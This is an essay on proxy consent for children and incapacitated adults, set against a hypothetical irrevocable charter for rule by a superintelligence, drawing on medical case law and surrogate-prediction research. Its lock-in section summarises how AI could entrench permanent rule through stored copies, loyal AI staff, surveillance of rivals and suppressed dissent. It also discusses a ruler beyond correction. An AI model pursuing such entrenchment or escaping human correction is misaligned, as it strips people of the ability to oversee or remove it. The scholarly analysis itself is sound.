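# Proxy consent for children and cognitively impaired people under superintelligent authority

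## What is proxy consent, and why would rule by a superintelligence raise it?

Proxy consent is permission that one person gives on behalf of another who cannot make the decision, as when a mother signs the form for her son's operation or a daughter agrees to her father's move into a care home. Medicine and law routinely rely on it, mostly for decisions about one person's body or property. The issue would arise on a far larger scale if people ever had to decide whether to be governed by a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly every cognitive task. More than two billion people could not decide for themselves, and their proxies' choice might bind them for the rest of their lives.

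A dependent is a person who needs someone else to make a decision for them, and a proxy is whoever makes it, whether a parent, a guardian, a court, a state or conceivably a machine. Dependents lack capacity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* defines, for medicine, as the ability to make one's own medical decisions. Many Western legal systems presume that adults have capacity, and sometimes that children who meet certain criteria do too. The encyclopedia, like most recent writing on the subject, divides capacity into four abilities: understanding, appreciation, reasoning and choice. Understanding is grasping the facts, and appreciation is recognizing that they apply to oneself. A patient who correctly recites the risks of gangrene but denies that the black foot is his lacks appreciation. Reasoning is weighing the options, and choice is settling on one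 and communicating it. Some writers also require a set of values to reason from.

Capacity is usually understood as specific to a particular decision, and the required level rises with the stakes. The same woman may be able to choose her clothes but not to decide about heart surgery. This requirement is hard to meet for rule by a superintelligence, because few decisions have higher stakes than a permanent change of ruler, and few voters of any age could claim to understand a mind far beyond their own. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds, so that citizens can follow their rulers' reasons and judge their record. Without that parity, a strict enough test of capacity would make every human a dependent. In practice, the legal standard is lower. An adult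 who can follow the main points in plain words and weigh them normally counts as capable. By that standard, most adults could vote on a superintelligent ruler and most young children could not.

### What consent does, and what a proxy can supply

Consent serves several purposes, and it is easy to show that a proxy can serve one of them and then assume, without further argument, that it can serve the others.

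Consent can give someone authority. Encyclopedia.com's *Informed Consent* describes one meaning of the term as an "autonomous authorization" of a medical intervention or of involvement in research. A patient who authorizes an operation gives the surgeon standing to act, rather than just putting up with the operation. Consent can also waive a right. According to Dougherty's *Consent* (2021), permissive consent releases people from duties, so a surgeon who would otherwise have a duty not to cut someone open may make the cut. Consent is also evidence. When a capable adult agrees to something, other people no longer have to guess what she wants.

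With capable adults the three usually arrive together. A proxy supplies them unequally.

Waiver looks the easiest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, nobody may substantially intervene on a capable adult without her informed and voluntary consent, even if the intervention would help her and her doctors recommend it. The exception is severe danger to third parties. If she lacks capacity, similar rules let an advance directive (instructions she left while capable) or a proxy provide consent instead. The rule that gives a proxy this power can also limit it. A father may release a surgeon from the duty not to cut his daughter, but nobody thinks this lets him release a stranger from the duty not to beat her.

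Evidence of what a dependent would want is often patchy. A wife of forty years may know very well what her husband would say, but her signature shows only what she thinks, and his old letters or present behaviour may show more. For a newborn there is almost no such evidence. Its absence matters more under substituted judgment, where the proxy must choose what the dependent would choose if able, than under best interests, where the proxy must choose what is best for the dependent all things considered. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed that a superintelligence infer what humans would agree on wanting if they knew more and thought better, and act on that. He calls this coherent extrapolated volition.

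Authority is the hardest thing for proxy consent to establish. When a father authorizes an operation on his daughter, the surgeon acquires standing to perform it, but that standing comes from the father's office and the law behind it. The daughter has authorized nobody. This hardly matters for an appendix operation, since all anyone wants is that the operation be permitted and sensible. It matters a good deal for a ruler whose claim to rule rests on the agreement of the ruled. The father's vote would show that he accepted the ruler, and perhaps that he accepted it for his daughter while she was in his charge. But the ruler's authority over her would continue after she grew up, when her father's had lapsed.

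Patients can withdraw consent to medical treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats an intervention as impermissible once the patient has changed her mind, even if she had agreed to it repeatedly before. A vote for a ruler whom nobody can later remove cannot be withdrawn, even when a capable adult casts it. But the adult gives up her own ability to refuse later, while a proxy gives up someone else's.

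### Who the dependents are

The basis for a proxy's decision depends on whether the dependent has had the capacity to consent, will have it, or has it only some of the time.

Children are by far the largest group. UNICEF's *The State of the World's Children 2024* (2024) puts their number at about 2.3 billion and expects roughly the same number in the 2050s. Health Policy Watch's *Nearly every child on earth now faces a climate hazard* (2026) repeats the 2.3 billion figure from a newer UNICEF report. This is about 28 per cent of the world population in 2024, which Liu (2024), in *How many children under 5 worldwide?*, gives as 8.16 billion, based on United Nations estimates. Children's capacity varies widely. Liu counts 647 million children under five, who could take no part in the decision, whereas many seventeen-year-olds would pass the test that the law applies to adults and lack a vote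 only because of their age. Most children will gain capacity and may later judge the decisions that proxies made for them.

Proxy consent is also needed for adults who have lost capacity. Dementia is the best-counted cause. WHO's *Dementia* (2026) gives a figure of 57 million people living with it in 2021, over 60 per cent of them in low- and middle-income countries, and nearly 10 million new cases a year. Not all of them lack capacity, because dementia worsens over time and people in its early stages can still make many decisions. WHO advises people with a diagnosis to make an advance plan and to identify people they trust to help communicate their choices. The dementia figure also leaves out people who lost capacity through strokes and head injuries. Adults who have lost capacity once made their own decisions, and some of them have left instructions.

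A much smaller group, including people with a profound intellectual disability from birth, never has capacity for decisions of this kind. They may have strong likes and attachments, but they have no earlier political opinions for a proxy to consult, and no one expects them to form any later.

Some people's capacity to make decisions fluctuates. Delirium, psychosis, severe bipolar disorder and dementia with Lewy bodies can all remove it for hours or months before it returns. The number of people worldwide who lack capacity would depend on the day and the decision, so a single figure would mean little. For most purposes, it is sensible to wait until the person regains capacity and then ask them. A vote held on one fixed date would exclude some people who were only temporarily unable to decide, but this is a stronger reason for a long voting period than for a proxy.

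### The charter

Superintelligent authority means that a superintelligence makes and enforces laws that bind everyone, as a government does. Suppose every country votes on the same charter to establish it. The charter has no procedure for repeal or amendment, and nobody can emigrate because it covers the whole planet. The arrangement is therefore irrevocable, meaning that the people under it have no effective way to end, amend or leave it. A right of repeal that the ruler could ignore without consequence would not count as effective. Suppose also that the votes are counted honestly and the system works as its designers describe. Dependents cast no ballots of their own, so either someone votes for them or other people's votes bind them.

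The charter differs from the power that modern states already give to unelected bodies such as central banks and constitutional courts, though a supporter might compare them. Rost explains that existing delegation works because a legislature or an electorate can monitor the body, judge its performance and take the power back. He assesses a milder arrangement, a superintelligence with bounded authority, on legitimacy, accountability, corrigibility (whether people can correct it or shut it down), non-domination, subsidiarity and institutional resilience, and finds structural failures on four of the six. Better design might repair two of these, the problems of scope and resilience, but citizens would still be unable to follow the ruler's reasons or effectively contest a power so far above their own. A charter that cannot be repealed rules out revocation from the start, so it should do worse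 on the same tests.

Rost reports that leaders of major AI laboratories project superintelligence "within years", but he also cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers whose median estimate for high-level machine intelligence was 2047. No AI system now holds this kind of authority, and his paper treats it as a possible future case.

### Could such a charter last?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) note in *AGI and Lock-in* that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after twelve years, but they argue that advanced AI could make such long-lasting rule possible. Their argument requires only artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

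Written constitutions preserve little of what their authors thought, so later readers have to guess how the text applies to new cases. A stored mind, whether a digital copy of a human brain or an AI built for the purpose, could answer questions about cases that nobody had foreseen. Digital copies also need not decay. If an institution keeps many copies, the chance that random local damage alters most of them falls exponentially with the number of copies. Correcting errors in computation also takes little extra work. With a standard method, a calculation of *w* operations takes on the order of *w* log *w* operations when error correction is included.

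Next, the institution needs staff that will act on the stored aims. Human officials have other aims too, such as status and survival, and when they die, their successors bring different ideas. AI systems could do all the necessary work without those other aims, and their builders could test them in many simulated situations. Their values might still drift as they learned. To guard against this, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system for each hard decision, or ask many systems with different backgrounds and follow the majority. At the extreme, it could forbid any line of thought that might unsettle the original values, which would halt philosophy.

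Finally, an institution with uncontested economic and military power could defend itself by scattering its copies across the Earth, building loyal AI systems in numbers far beyond any opposition, and watching everyone who might construct a rival. The threats that brought down past states would be much weaker. A world government would face no foreign invaders, except possibly aliens. Its AI systems would not age, and if it had no human soldiers, it would have no army that could mutiny. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could pursue its aims for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

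The paper's argument depends on demanding assumptions. Someone must first solve the alignment problem, that is, learn how to give AI systems the aims their builders intend, which nobody had done when the paper appeared. A large majority of the world's economic and military powers must also agree to set up the institution and arm it. The paper claims only that this is feasible, not that it is likely, and allows that almost no one might want to build an institution that its own founders could never change. It treats the steps about storage and defence as solid and the step about stable motives as less certain, since it cannot rule out every source of drift. Its most confident claim is for millions of years on Earth, which a society willing to stagnate could manage. It puts the feasibility of a society that lasts a trillion years at 20 per cent or more.

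Most of this range does not matter for dependents. A child alive today loses any chance to reject the charter if it lasts ninety years, and the claim that it will last that long is far weaker than the claim that it will last a million. The step about motives is still the doubtful one, but it only has to support the weaker claim.

According to the paper, an institution can also be stable against everything except chosen sources of change, such as democratic voting. The technology that would protect a charter without repeal could therefore protect a right of repeal for just as long, so leaving that right out is the drafters' choice. The paper also describes how stability could grow gradually: an institution might at first expect to last a few decades, then invest in lasting for centuries. A proxy who agreed to a trial period might thus have agreed to something permanent, without any later vote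 at which to object.

### Three people

Three invented people, none of whom can answer for themselves, will stand for those whom the vote would bind.

Leila is six. She can vote on where her class goes for its summer trip, but she cannot understand what a charter is or what "for ever" would mean in one. She will be old enough to vote in twelve years, but if the charter passes, she will never have a vote on who rules her.

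Harold is eighty-one and has advanced dementia. Nine years ago, soon after his diagnosis and while he still had capacity, he wrote and signed a statement opposing rule by AI on any terms. He no longer remembers the statement and cannot follow the question. He seems content, and his carers see no sign of distress when they mention the charter.

Bridget is thirty-four and has had a profound intellectual disability since birth. She does not speak, but she clearly shows which people, foods and music she likes. Her brother, who is her guardian, reads her moods well and can say a great deal about what pleases her, but he cannot say how she would vote.

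## Who may decide for a child or an impaired adult, and by what standard?

Leila's father signs her hospital form, Harold's daughter pays his care-home bills and Bridget's brother chooses her dentist. All three act as proxies, but each gets the authority in a different way. How a proxy gets authority usually determines what that authority covers, how long it lasts and who can take it away.

### How proxies get their power

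Parents need no appointment to speak for their minor children. The common law has let them do so for centuries, as Justice Potter Stewart noted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Parham v. J. R.* (1979), a case about parents who commit children to mental hospitals. Chief Justice Warren Burger's majority opinion justified the rule by presuming that parents have the maturity, experience and judgment that children lack, and that natural affection leads them to act in their children's best interests. Evidence of neglect or abuse can rebut these presumptions. The gap in judgment narrows as a child grows up, and parental power ends when she becomes an adult.

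In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* lets anyone who is 18 or over and has capacity choose a proxy in advance by making a lasting power of attorney. The document appoints an attorney to decide about that person's welfare, property or both. He may decide about her welfare only when she lacks capacity or he reasonably believes that she does. She can attach conditions, and she can revoke the power whenever she has capacity. He cannot name his own successor, and he can refuse life-sustaining treatment for her only if the document expressly says so. Of all proxies, an attorney comes closest to acting with the dependent's own consent, because she chose him. Harold could have appointed one when he wrote his statement. Bridget has never been able to, and Leila is still too young.

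When no one holds such a power, a court can make the decision itself or appoint a deputy (in many other countries, a guardian) to make decisions from then on. Under the Act, judges must prefer making the decision themselves to appointing a deputy, and must limit the scope and duration of a deputy's powers as far as is reasonably practicable. A deputy cannot decide any matter that he has good reason to think the person can decide for herself.

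Under the doctrine of parens patriae, Latin for "parent of the country", the state has the power and duty to protect people who cannot protect themselves. The New Jersey Supreme Court relied on this doctrine in *Matter of Conroy* (1985), a case about an elderly nursing-home patient. An incompetent adult, like a child, is a ward of the state, so a court may let someone decide in her best interests even if nobody can establish her wishes. Parens patriae also lets the state take children from parents who harm them and become the children's proxy itself.

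Some of the children in Parham were wards of this kind. The majority presumed that Georgia, like a parent, would act in their interests, although the presumption rested on a statute rather than affection, and a ward might have no adult who knew him well. Justice William Brennan objected that, by the same logic, criminal trials would be unnecessary, since prosecutors have a duty not to prosecute innocent people. His objection would be even stronger in a vote on the charter, because a government that had helped draft the text might cast the votes of the orphans in its care.

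### The usual limits

The Mental Capacity Act also requires a proxy, before deciding anything, to consider whether a course less restrictive of the person's rights and freedom would achieve the purpose as effectively. The proxy does not have to take that course, but must consider options that nobody has proposed. A conscientious proxy with a vote on the charter would therefore ask whether a superintelligence could do as much good under a charter with a right of repeal. The drafters could have included that right but did not, which gives the proxy some reason to vote no and hope for a better draft.

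Other rules guard against self-dealing. An attorney may give the person's money only to charities she might have supported, or to her relatives and friends on occasions such as birthdays and weddings. The attorney may receive such gifts too, but every gift must be reasonable for the size of her estate. Only the court, not a deputy, can write her will or settle her property on other people.

These rules work because a proxy's conflict of interest usually shows up in a transaction that a court can forbid. Under the charter, every human proxy would have a personal stake that these rules could not cover. Leila's father would live under the same ruler as Leila, which gives him a reason to choose carefully, but their interests could still differ. A man of seventy with a disease that only a superintelligence could cure stands to gain a great deal and would risk perhaps fifteen years under a bad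 ruler, while his granddaughter would risk eighty. He could vote yes on her behalf in good faith without noticing that his own interests had influenced him.

Courts and officials also review what proxies do. An English court can require a deputy to post security and report to an official, the Public Guardian, and it can revoke his powers if he acts against the person's interests. In Massachusetts, judges make some of the gravest medical decisions themselves. *In the Matter of Spring* (1980), a ruling by the state's highest court, held that a lower court had wrongly left the decision about a man's life-prolonging treatment to his doctor, wife and son. A judge had to decide, and could revise the order if the man's condition or the available treatments changed. According to the Committee for Public Counsel Services' *Substituted Judgment and Extraordinary Treatment* (2014), a guide to Massachusetts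 practice, the judge may rule only after a full hearing at which the person is present and has the right to a lawyer, at public expense if she is poor.

### What review of a parent's decision requires

Parents get more latitude than other proxies, so Parham is a useful test of how much review their decisions need. One of the children, J. L., was six, Leila's age, when his mother asked a Georgia state hospital in 1970 to admit him indefinitely. His school had expelled him as uncontrollable. Another, J. R., had lived in seven foster homes before the state had him admitted at age seven. In 1975 the two boys sued for a less drastic placement. A federal district court ruled that Georgia had to give such children a hearing before an impartial tribunal, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling.

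Burger's majority held that parents cannot always have "absolute and unreviewable discretion" to commit a child, because the risk of error is too great. But a child's objection does not by itself transfer the decision to the state. The Constitution requires a neutral person to interview the child and consult all available sources, including parents, schools and social agencies. That person must have the authority to refuse admission. An independent reviewer must then check periodically whether the child still needs to be committed.

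The neutral person can be a doctor on the hospital's staff if he is free to make his own judgment. Burger saw no need for a judge or a formal hearing. He thought a hearing would set parent against child and might discourage parents from seeking help at all. He also thought it would take psychiatrists away from their patients for little benefit, since studies he cited found that commitment hearings lasted less than ten minutes on average. Georgia's doctors did at least use their power to refuse. One hospital turned away about a quarter of the patients community clinics referred to it, and another turned away half of the children.

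Brennan, with two other justices, agreed that parents could have a child admitted without a prior hearing, but he wanted a hearing soon afterwards, with someone to speak for the child. He argued that parents often commit a child because of family upheavals that have little to do with the child's condition, and that psychiatrists tend to admit when in doubt. He cited a National Institute of Mental Health finding that only 36 per cent of the patients under 20 at one large hospital needed to be there. Tiano's law-journal note on the decision, *Parham v. J.R.*, also criticizes the lack of special safeguards for mature minors and wards of the state. Burger could answer that the district court had not found a single instance of bad faith by a parent. Still, the average stay was 71 days at one Georgia hospital and 456 at another, and he conceded that the record did not explain the second figure.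 That looks more like a failure of later review, which Brennan wanted to strengthen, than of admission.

Leila's father's vote would fare badly by this standard. A reviewer could interview Leila and look into her background, but she could tell him little of use, and most of what he found would apply to any other six-year-old. To refuse the father's choice, he would need something like the medical criteria that Georgia's doctors used, and no profession has criteria for permanent rulers. A neutral reviewer would also be hard to find, because any human would have to live under the charter and a superintelligence would be judging its own application. Even if these problems were solved, periodic review, which Burger called a "necessary check against possible arbitrariness in the initial admission decision", would be impossible because nobody could act on a bad finding after a yes vote.

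### Best interests

Reviewing a proxy's decisions requires a standard, and the most common is the dependent's best interests. In English law, this standard is much more structured than its name suggests, and doesn't simply let the proxy do whatever he thinks is good for the dependent.

Suppose that Harold's daughter must decide for him under section 4 of the Mental Capacity Act. She may not simply infer what is good for him from his age, his appearance or his diagnosis. She must consider every relevant circumstance that she knows of, and then take several steps:

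1. She asks whether he is likely to regain capacity for this decision, and when. With advanced dementia, he is not.
2. She helps him to take part in the decision as fully as he can.
3. She considers his past and present wishes and feelings, and in particular any relevant written statement that he made while he had capacity.
4. She considers the beliefs and values that would be likely to influence him, and anything else that he would be likely to take into account.
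5. She consults his carers, others with an interest in his welfare, anyone he has named for the purpose, and any attorney or deputy, where this is practicable and appropriate.

When a decision concerns life-sustaining treatment, the decision-maker must also not be motivated by a wish to bring about the person's death. Harold's daughter has complied if she has done all this and reasonably believes her choice is in his best interests.

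The section requires whoever decides to consider both Harold's signed statement and his evident contentment now, but it doesn't specify how much weight to give each. Two conscientious daughters could therefore follow every step and vote in opposite ways. The Act does give special force to advance decisions to refuse medical treatment, which limit even an attorney's authority over welfare. But Harold used his statement to refuse a form of government, so it counts only as evidence.

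Most of the Act does not cover children under 16, for whom the main international standard is Article 3 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989). It makes the child's best interests "a primary consideration" in all actions concerning children by courts, legislatures, administrative authorities and welfare institutions. Legislators who put the charter to a vote would therefore have to consider children's interests themselves, and could not leave the matter to parents. Other considerations can sometimes outweigh those interests, because they are a primary consideration and not the only one. The article also obliges states to ensure the protection and care that children need, taking account of their parents' rights and duties. It contains no steps like those in section 4 of the Act.

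One of those steps is worth applying to Leila's case. If a person will probably gain capacity and a decision can wait until then, a proxy has good reason not to make it. A proxy who decides for Leila now must explain why the charter would be good for her and why it cannot wait until she is old enough to vote.

### Substituted judgment

Substituted judgment began as a rule about money. Justice Liacos (1977), in *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz*, traces it to an English case of 1816. The court approved a gift from a mentally ill man's estate to someone he had no duty to support, because he would have made the gift himself. In 1969 a Kentucky court used similar reasoning to let surgeons transplant a kidney from an incompetent donor, because it thought that the donor and recipient would both benefit and that the donor would have agreed. Courts have thus used substituted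 judgment, which is meant to follow the dependent person's own choice, to benefit other people.

Its best-known application came in *Matter of Quinlan* (1976). Karen Ann Quinlan suffered severe brain damage at 21 after she stopped breathing, and her father asked permission to turn off her respirator. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that her right of privacy included a right to refuse the treatment, and that the only practical way to preserve this right was to let her guardian and family judge, as best they could, whether she would use it. They also had to consult her doctors and a hospital ethics committee. The court added that society should accept their answer because the overwhelming majority of people would choose the same for themselves or for those closest to them.

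In conversations about other people who were terminally ill, Quinlan had reportedly said that she would not want extraordinary measures to prolong her life. The state's Attorney General objected to this evidence, and the court disregarded it. Peculiarly, the court instead relied on what most people would do to determine what she would have chosen.

The same court admitted its mistake nine years later in *Matter of Conroy*. Claire Conroy was 84, severely impaired but conscious, and received food and medicine through a tube in her nose. She died during the litigation, but the court still ruled, six to one (Los Angeles Times, 1985). It set out three tests for ending life-sustaining treatment, ordered from the most knowledge of the patient's wishes to the least.

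Under the subjective test, it must be clear that this particular patient would have refused the treatment in these circumstances. The evidence might be a living will, remarks to relatives, religious beliefs or a pattern of earlier medical decisions. Its weight depends on how recent, consistent and specific it is, and on how carefully the patient had thought about the matter. For example, a written position that a patient held for years may be strong evidence, unlike an offhand remark he made twenty years earlier, when he was young and healthy.

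The limited-objective test applies when there is some trustworthy evidence that the patient would have refused treatment, but too little for clear proof. The proxy must also show that the patient is in unavoidable pain and the burdens of life with the treatment markedly outweigh its pleasures. If there is no evidence of the patient's wishes, only the pure-objective test remains. It requires that the burdens clearly and markedly outweigh the benefits, and that the pain be so severe that continued treatment would be inhumane. If a patient once asked to be kept alive in spite of any pain, that request prevails. *Matter of Peter by Johanning* (1987), a later New Jersey decision, confirms that the ombudsman who oversees such cases may approve ending treatment only if doing so passes one of the three tests.

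The less a proxy knows about the patient's wishes, the more suffering he has to prove. The Conroy court thought it "naive to pretend" that the right to self-determination justifies a proxy's decision when there is no adequate proof of those wishes, so his authority then rests on parens patriae instead. The court barred him from considering the patient's social usefulness or the value of her life to others.

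Missouri required more proof of a patient's wishes than many families could give. Nancy Cruzan had been in a vegetative state since a car crash in 1983, and her parents wanted to end her tube feeding. She had once told a housemate that she would not want to live unless she could do so at least halfway normally. Missouri's highest court found this remark insufficient because it required clear and convincing evidence of her wishes. That standard lies between the "more likely than not" of ordinary civil cases and proof beyond reasonable doubt. In Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that the Constitution allowed Missouri to require such evidence but did not oblige other states to do the same. The majority reasoned that a mistaken decision to continue treatment can be corrected later, but a mistaken decision to stop cannot. Brennan, again in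 dissent, replied that from the patient's point of view a mistake in either direction is irrevocable.

### People who never had capacity

All these patients had once held views of their own, even if those views were hard to prove, but Joseph Saikewicz never had. He was 67, with a mental age of under three, and had lived in state institutions since 1923. He did not speak and could not answer when doctors asked whether he was in pain. In April 1976 they diagnosed an incurable leukaemia. Chemotherapy offered a 30 to 40 per cent chance of a remission, probably lasting two to thirteen months, but it would make him very sick for reasons he could not understand. Without it, he would probably die within weeks or months, and fairly painlessly. Most patients who can choose accept the chemotherapy. His two sisters preferred not to be involved. A guardian the court appointed for the case advised against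 treatment, the judge agreed, and the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld the decision. Saikewicz died that September without pain.

Liacos insisted that this was substituted judgment, though the court could have called it a decision about Saikewicz's best interests. The proxy must make the choice that Saikewicz would make if he were competent, "but taking into account the present and future incompetency of the individual". This means imagining, strangely, a competent Saikewicz who knows that he will soon be unable to understand what is happening to him. The exercise helped Liacos explain why most people's preference for chemotherapy proved so little. Ordinary patients know why they are suffering and what they hope to gain. It would be fairer to ask how many people would accept treatment if they knew only that strangers would take them somewhere unfamiliar, perhaps restrain them and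 cause them pain, for benefits they could not understand.

Liacos also argued from equality. A competent patient may refuse a treatment that brings much suffering and little extra life. If the state always imposes that treatment on people who cannot speak for themselves, it gives them fewer choices than everyone else and treats them as people of lesser worth.

New York's highest court refused to follow him in the Storar case (1981). John Storar was 52, had bladder cancer and had been profoundly disabled all his life. His mother wanted to stop his blood transfusions. The court thought it unrealistic to ask what he would want if he were competent. It treated him as the law treats an infant, whose parent may not withhold life-saving treatment, and ruled against her. In the same judgment, the court allowed a respirator to be withdrawn from a member of a Catholic religious order because, as *Matter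 of Conroy* recounts, he had said more than once in formal discussions of the Quinlan case that he would not want such measures. The court therefore objected to substituted judgment only where the patient had made no earlier judgment to go by.

On this narrow point New York seems right. Equality is a good reason to let someone refuse burdensome treatment on Saikewicz's behalf, but it doesn't require treating the refusal as his own choice. The decision in his case actually rested on the fear, pain and confusion that chemotherapy would have caused him, and a best-interests test can count all of those. Liacos himself accepted that it might be necessary to rely more on objective criteria for such a patient. But the New York rule has a serious fault of its own. If a proxy may never refuse life-saving treatment for someone like Storar, even great suffering cannot justify a refusal. An opinion in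 *Matter of Jobes* (1987), again from New Jersey, warned that courts would soon face patients whose choice nobody had any basis for determining. Some disability advocates reject both approaches because they object to anyone deciding for another person.

### The standards and the charter

English law does not let a proxy vote on behalf of someone who lacks capacity. But suppose the charter's drafters let each dependent's proxy cast a ballot, and the proxies sincerely try to apply these standards.

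| | Substituted judgment | Best interests |
|---|---|---|
| **Leila, 6** | No answer. She has no political views yet, and nobody knows what she will think at eighteen. | Probably wait, unless delay would put her in serious danger. |
| **Harold, 81** | Vote no, as his signed statement says. | Uncertain. The statement counts, but so do his present comfort and any treatment that the ruler could offer. |
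| **Bridget, 34** | No answer in New York. In Massachusetts, whatever suits her life as it is. | Depends on whether she would keep the people, routines and care that she values. |

The standards conflict most sharply over Harold. He probably has only a few years to live, so the lack of a right of repeal would do him little harm, and a superintelligence that could slow his dementia might do him a great deal of good. A proxy who looked mainly at his welfare could easily vote yes. To do so under substituted judgment, she would have to justify setting aside his statement. *Matter of Guardianship of Roe* (1981), another Massachusetts case, gives great weight to a preference that someone expressed while presumably competent, unless he in fact lacked capacity at the time or would on reflection abandon it in his changed circumstances. Harold had capacity. His daughter might argue that he never imagined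 a system as benign as this one, but he opposed rule by AI "on any terms", which seems to cover benign systems too. Conroy's subjective test, if a court extended it from medicine to government, would probably lead to a no vote as well.

For Bridget, the Massachusetts version of substituted judgment adds nothing to the best-interests standard, because all her brother knows about her is what pleases or distresses her. Repeal matters to her, though he might think otherwise because she would never vote for it. If the ruler neglected people with profound disabilities, Bridget would depend on others to remove it, and the charter would leave them unable to do so.

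Leila's case depends on what a proxy should do when the evidence does not settle the question. The New Jersey court thought it best to err in favour of preserving life, and Missouri kept treatment going until the family had proved its case. A proxy who reasoned in the same way would vote no for Leila, since people could adopt the charter later but could never repeal it. The charter's supporters could reply, following Brennan, that a child who dies of a curable disease while the world waits has also suffered something irreversible. Their reply is strong only if the danger is real and a revocable arrangement could not deal with it, and a proxy would need evidence on both points.

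Proxies could also reach opposite decisions for different children. The standards come from cases about one person at a time, in which a judge could order chemotherapy for one patient and refuse it for another. The parents of a dying girl might honestly conclude that a superintelligent ruler would be in her best interests, while Leila's parents concluded the opposite for Leila. A charter for the whole planet could not follow both conclusions, because it would have to apply to both girls or to neither.

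## Can a person or a machine tell what a dependent would choose?

Substituted judgment works only if someone can tell what the dependent would choose. Harold's daughter has known him all her life and would probably say she can. Researchers have tested how well relatives like her predict choices about medical treatment, though not about forms of government, and the relatives did worse than most families would expect.

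### How well relatives predict

In the usual test, a researcher describes an illness to a patient who still has capacity and asks whether he would want a certain treatment. The person who would decide for him then tries, separately, to predict his answer. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma for months, breathing through a machine and unlikely to wake, and both are asked whether he would want doctors to try to revive him if his heart stopped.

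*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review by David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler, found 16 published studies of this kind, covering 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies, and 19,526 pairs of answers. The proxies predicted the patient's choice correctly 68 per cent of the time. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question would be right 50 per cent of the time, so knowing the patient for years improved their accuracy by about 18 percentage points.

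Proxies whom the patients had picked themselves predicted the patients' choices no better than next of kin did, and neither did proxies who had already discussed treatment with the patient. *I Wish I Knew*, a later study of older couples, cites evidence that such conversations make proxies less likely to say they don't know, but don't make their predictions more accurate.

Proxies seem to go wrong partly because they assume the other person would choose as they would. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in romantic relationships to make imaginary end-of-life decisions for themselves and for their partners, and to predict what their partners would do. The participants expected their partners to decide much as they would themselves. This assumption works well for couples who agree but fails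 when they differ, which is when a separate prediction is needed. If Leila's father were asked how she would vote, he would probably say how he would vote himself.

All these figures come from people who could answer for themselves, because the researchers needed real answers to check the predictions against. Harold could have taken the test before his dementia advanced, but Leila and Bridget could not have taken it at all. The subject was also fairly familiar, since many people have watched a relative die in hospital, whereas nobody has lived under a superintelligent ruler. The 68 per cent therefore describes what should be the easiest cases, adults with views of their own on a subject they know something about.

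Harold wrote his answer down, so his daughter has something better than a prediction. But most people leave no instructions even about medical treatment, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, a review of the arguments for and against predicting preferences by machine. Existing instructions often don't cover the situation that arises.

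### Preference predictors

If relatives misjudge one answer in three, statistical predictions might be more accurate. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) proposed a computer database of what different kinds of people want in different medical circumstances. In its example, a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease develops pneumonia. His doctor enters these facts, and the computer estimates how likely he is to want antibiotics. If 90 per cent of highly educated Native American men over 50 would refuse them in his condition, he probably would too.

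Nobody had the data for such a system, so the three researchers tested a crude substitute derived from surveys of Americans in general. Their rule predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if it gave him at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would refuse it otherwise. The rule was based only on the patient's prognosis. It was right in 78.5 per cent of cases, while human proxies facing the same scenarios were right in 78.4 per cent. Both did better than the 68 per cent in the earlier review, probably because the usable scenarios were easier.

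Families predicted patients' choices no more accurately than the rule did, but the two may have been wrong about different patients. The rule is wrong about every patient who disagrees with the majority, while a wife may know that her husband is one of them. Shalowitz and colleagues acknowledged that their rule missed Americans who would want treatment even in a coma, and hoped that better data would identify them.

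In 2014 Wendler and Annette Rid turned the idea into a formal proposal for a Patient Preference Predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, they wanted large surveys to record people's circumstances, values and experiences along with their choices in imagined medical situations. A statistical model would then estimate an incapacitated patient's preference from traits such as age, education, religion and marital status.

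One objection is that such a model replaces a person's own values with the average values of people like him. In medicine this objection is not decisive, because a correlation may be better evidence than a relative's hunch, and a doctor can use it without treating it as the patient's own decision. The difference between evidence of a choice and the choice itself is easier to see in politics. Pollsters predict votes from age, religion and education, sometimes very well, but no country counts those predictions as votes for people who stay at home.

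Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, propose a system that would learn from the individual instead. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, a critique of the proposal, describes the system as a large language model given extra training on a patient's digital footprint, including social media posts. Earp and colleagues argue that the system is technically feasible, but it may still predict poorly. To find out, researchers can test it as they have tested relatives, by asking people with capacity what they want, hiding their answers from the system and counting how many it gets right.

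Personalized prediction is most attractive when no option is plainly best. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* notes that if one treatment were clearly superior, doctors could just give it. Often the right choice depends on how the patient would weigh risks against benefits, and a relative may find it very stressful to guess this alone. The charter poses such a question, since sensible adults could weigh a cure for cancer against a right of repeal quite differently.

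A personalized predictor might use decades of Harold's letters and emails to estimate whether he would have softened his position after hearing what the system could do. But his daughter should be suspicious of an estimate that contradicts his signed statement, because he knew his own views when he wrote it, and the estimate would be a guess about how they might have changed.

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits substituted judgment into a factual question, what the patient would have decided with capacity, and a moral claim, that the proxy should do the same. For an adult, the moral claim rests on respect for a person who once ran his own life, which Leila has never done. A model trained on her drawings and chatter might predict her next birthday wish, and one trained on thousands of childhoods might predict how women with her background tend to vote. But her father couldn't learn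 what Leila has decided from either model, however much data it had, because she hasn't decided anything.

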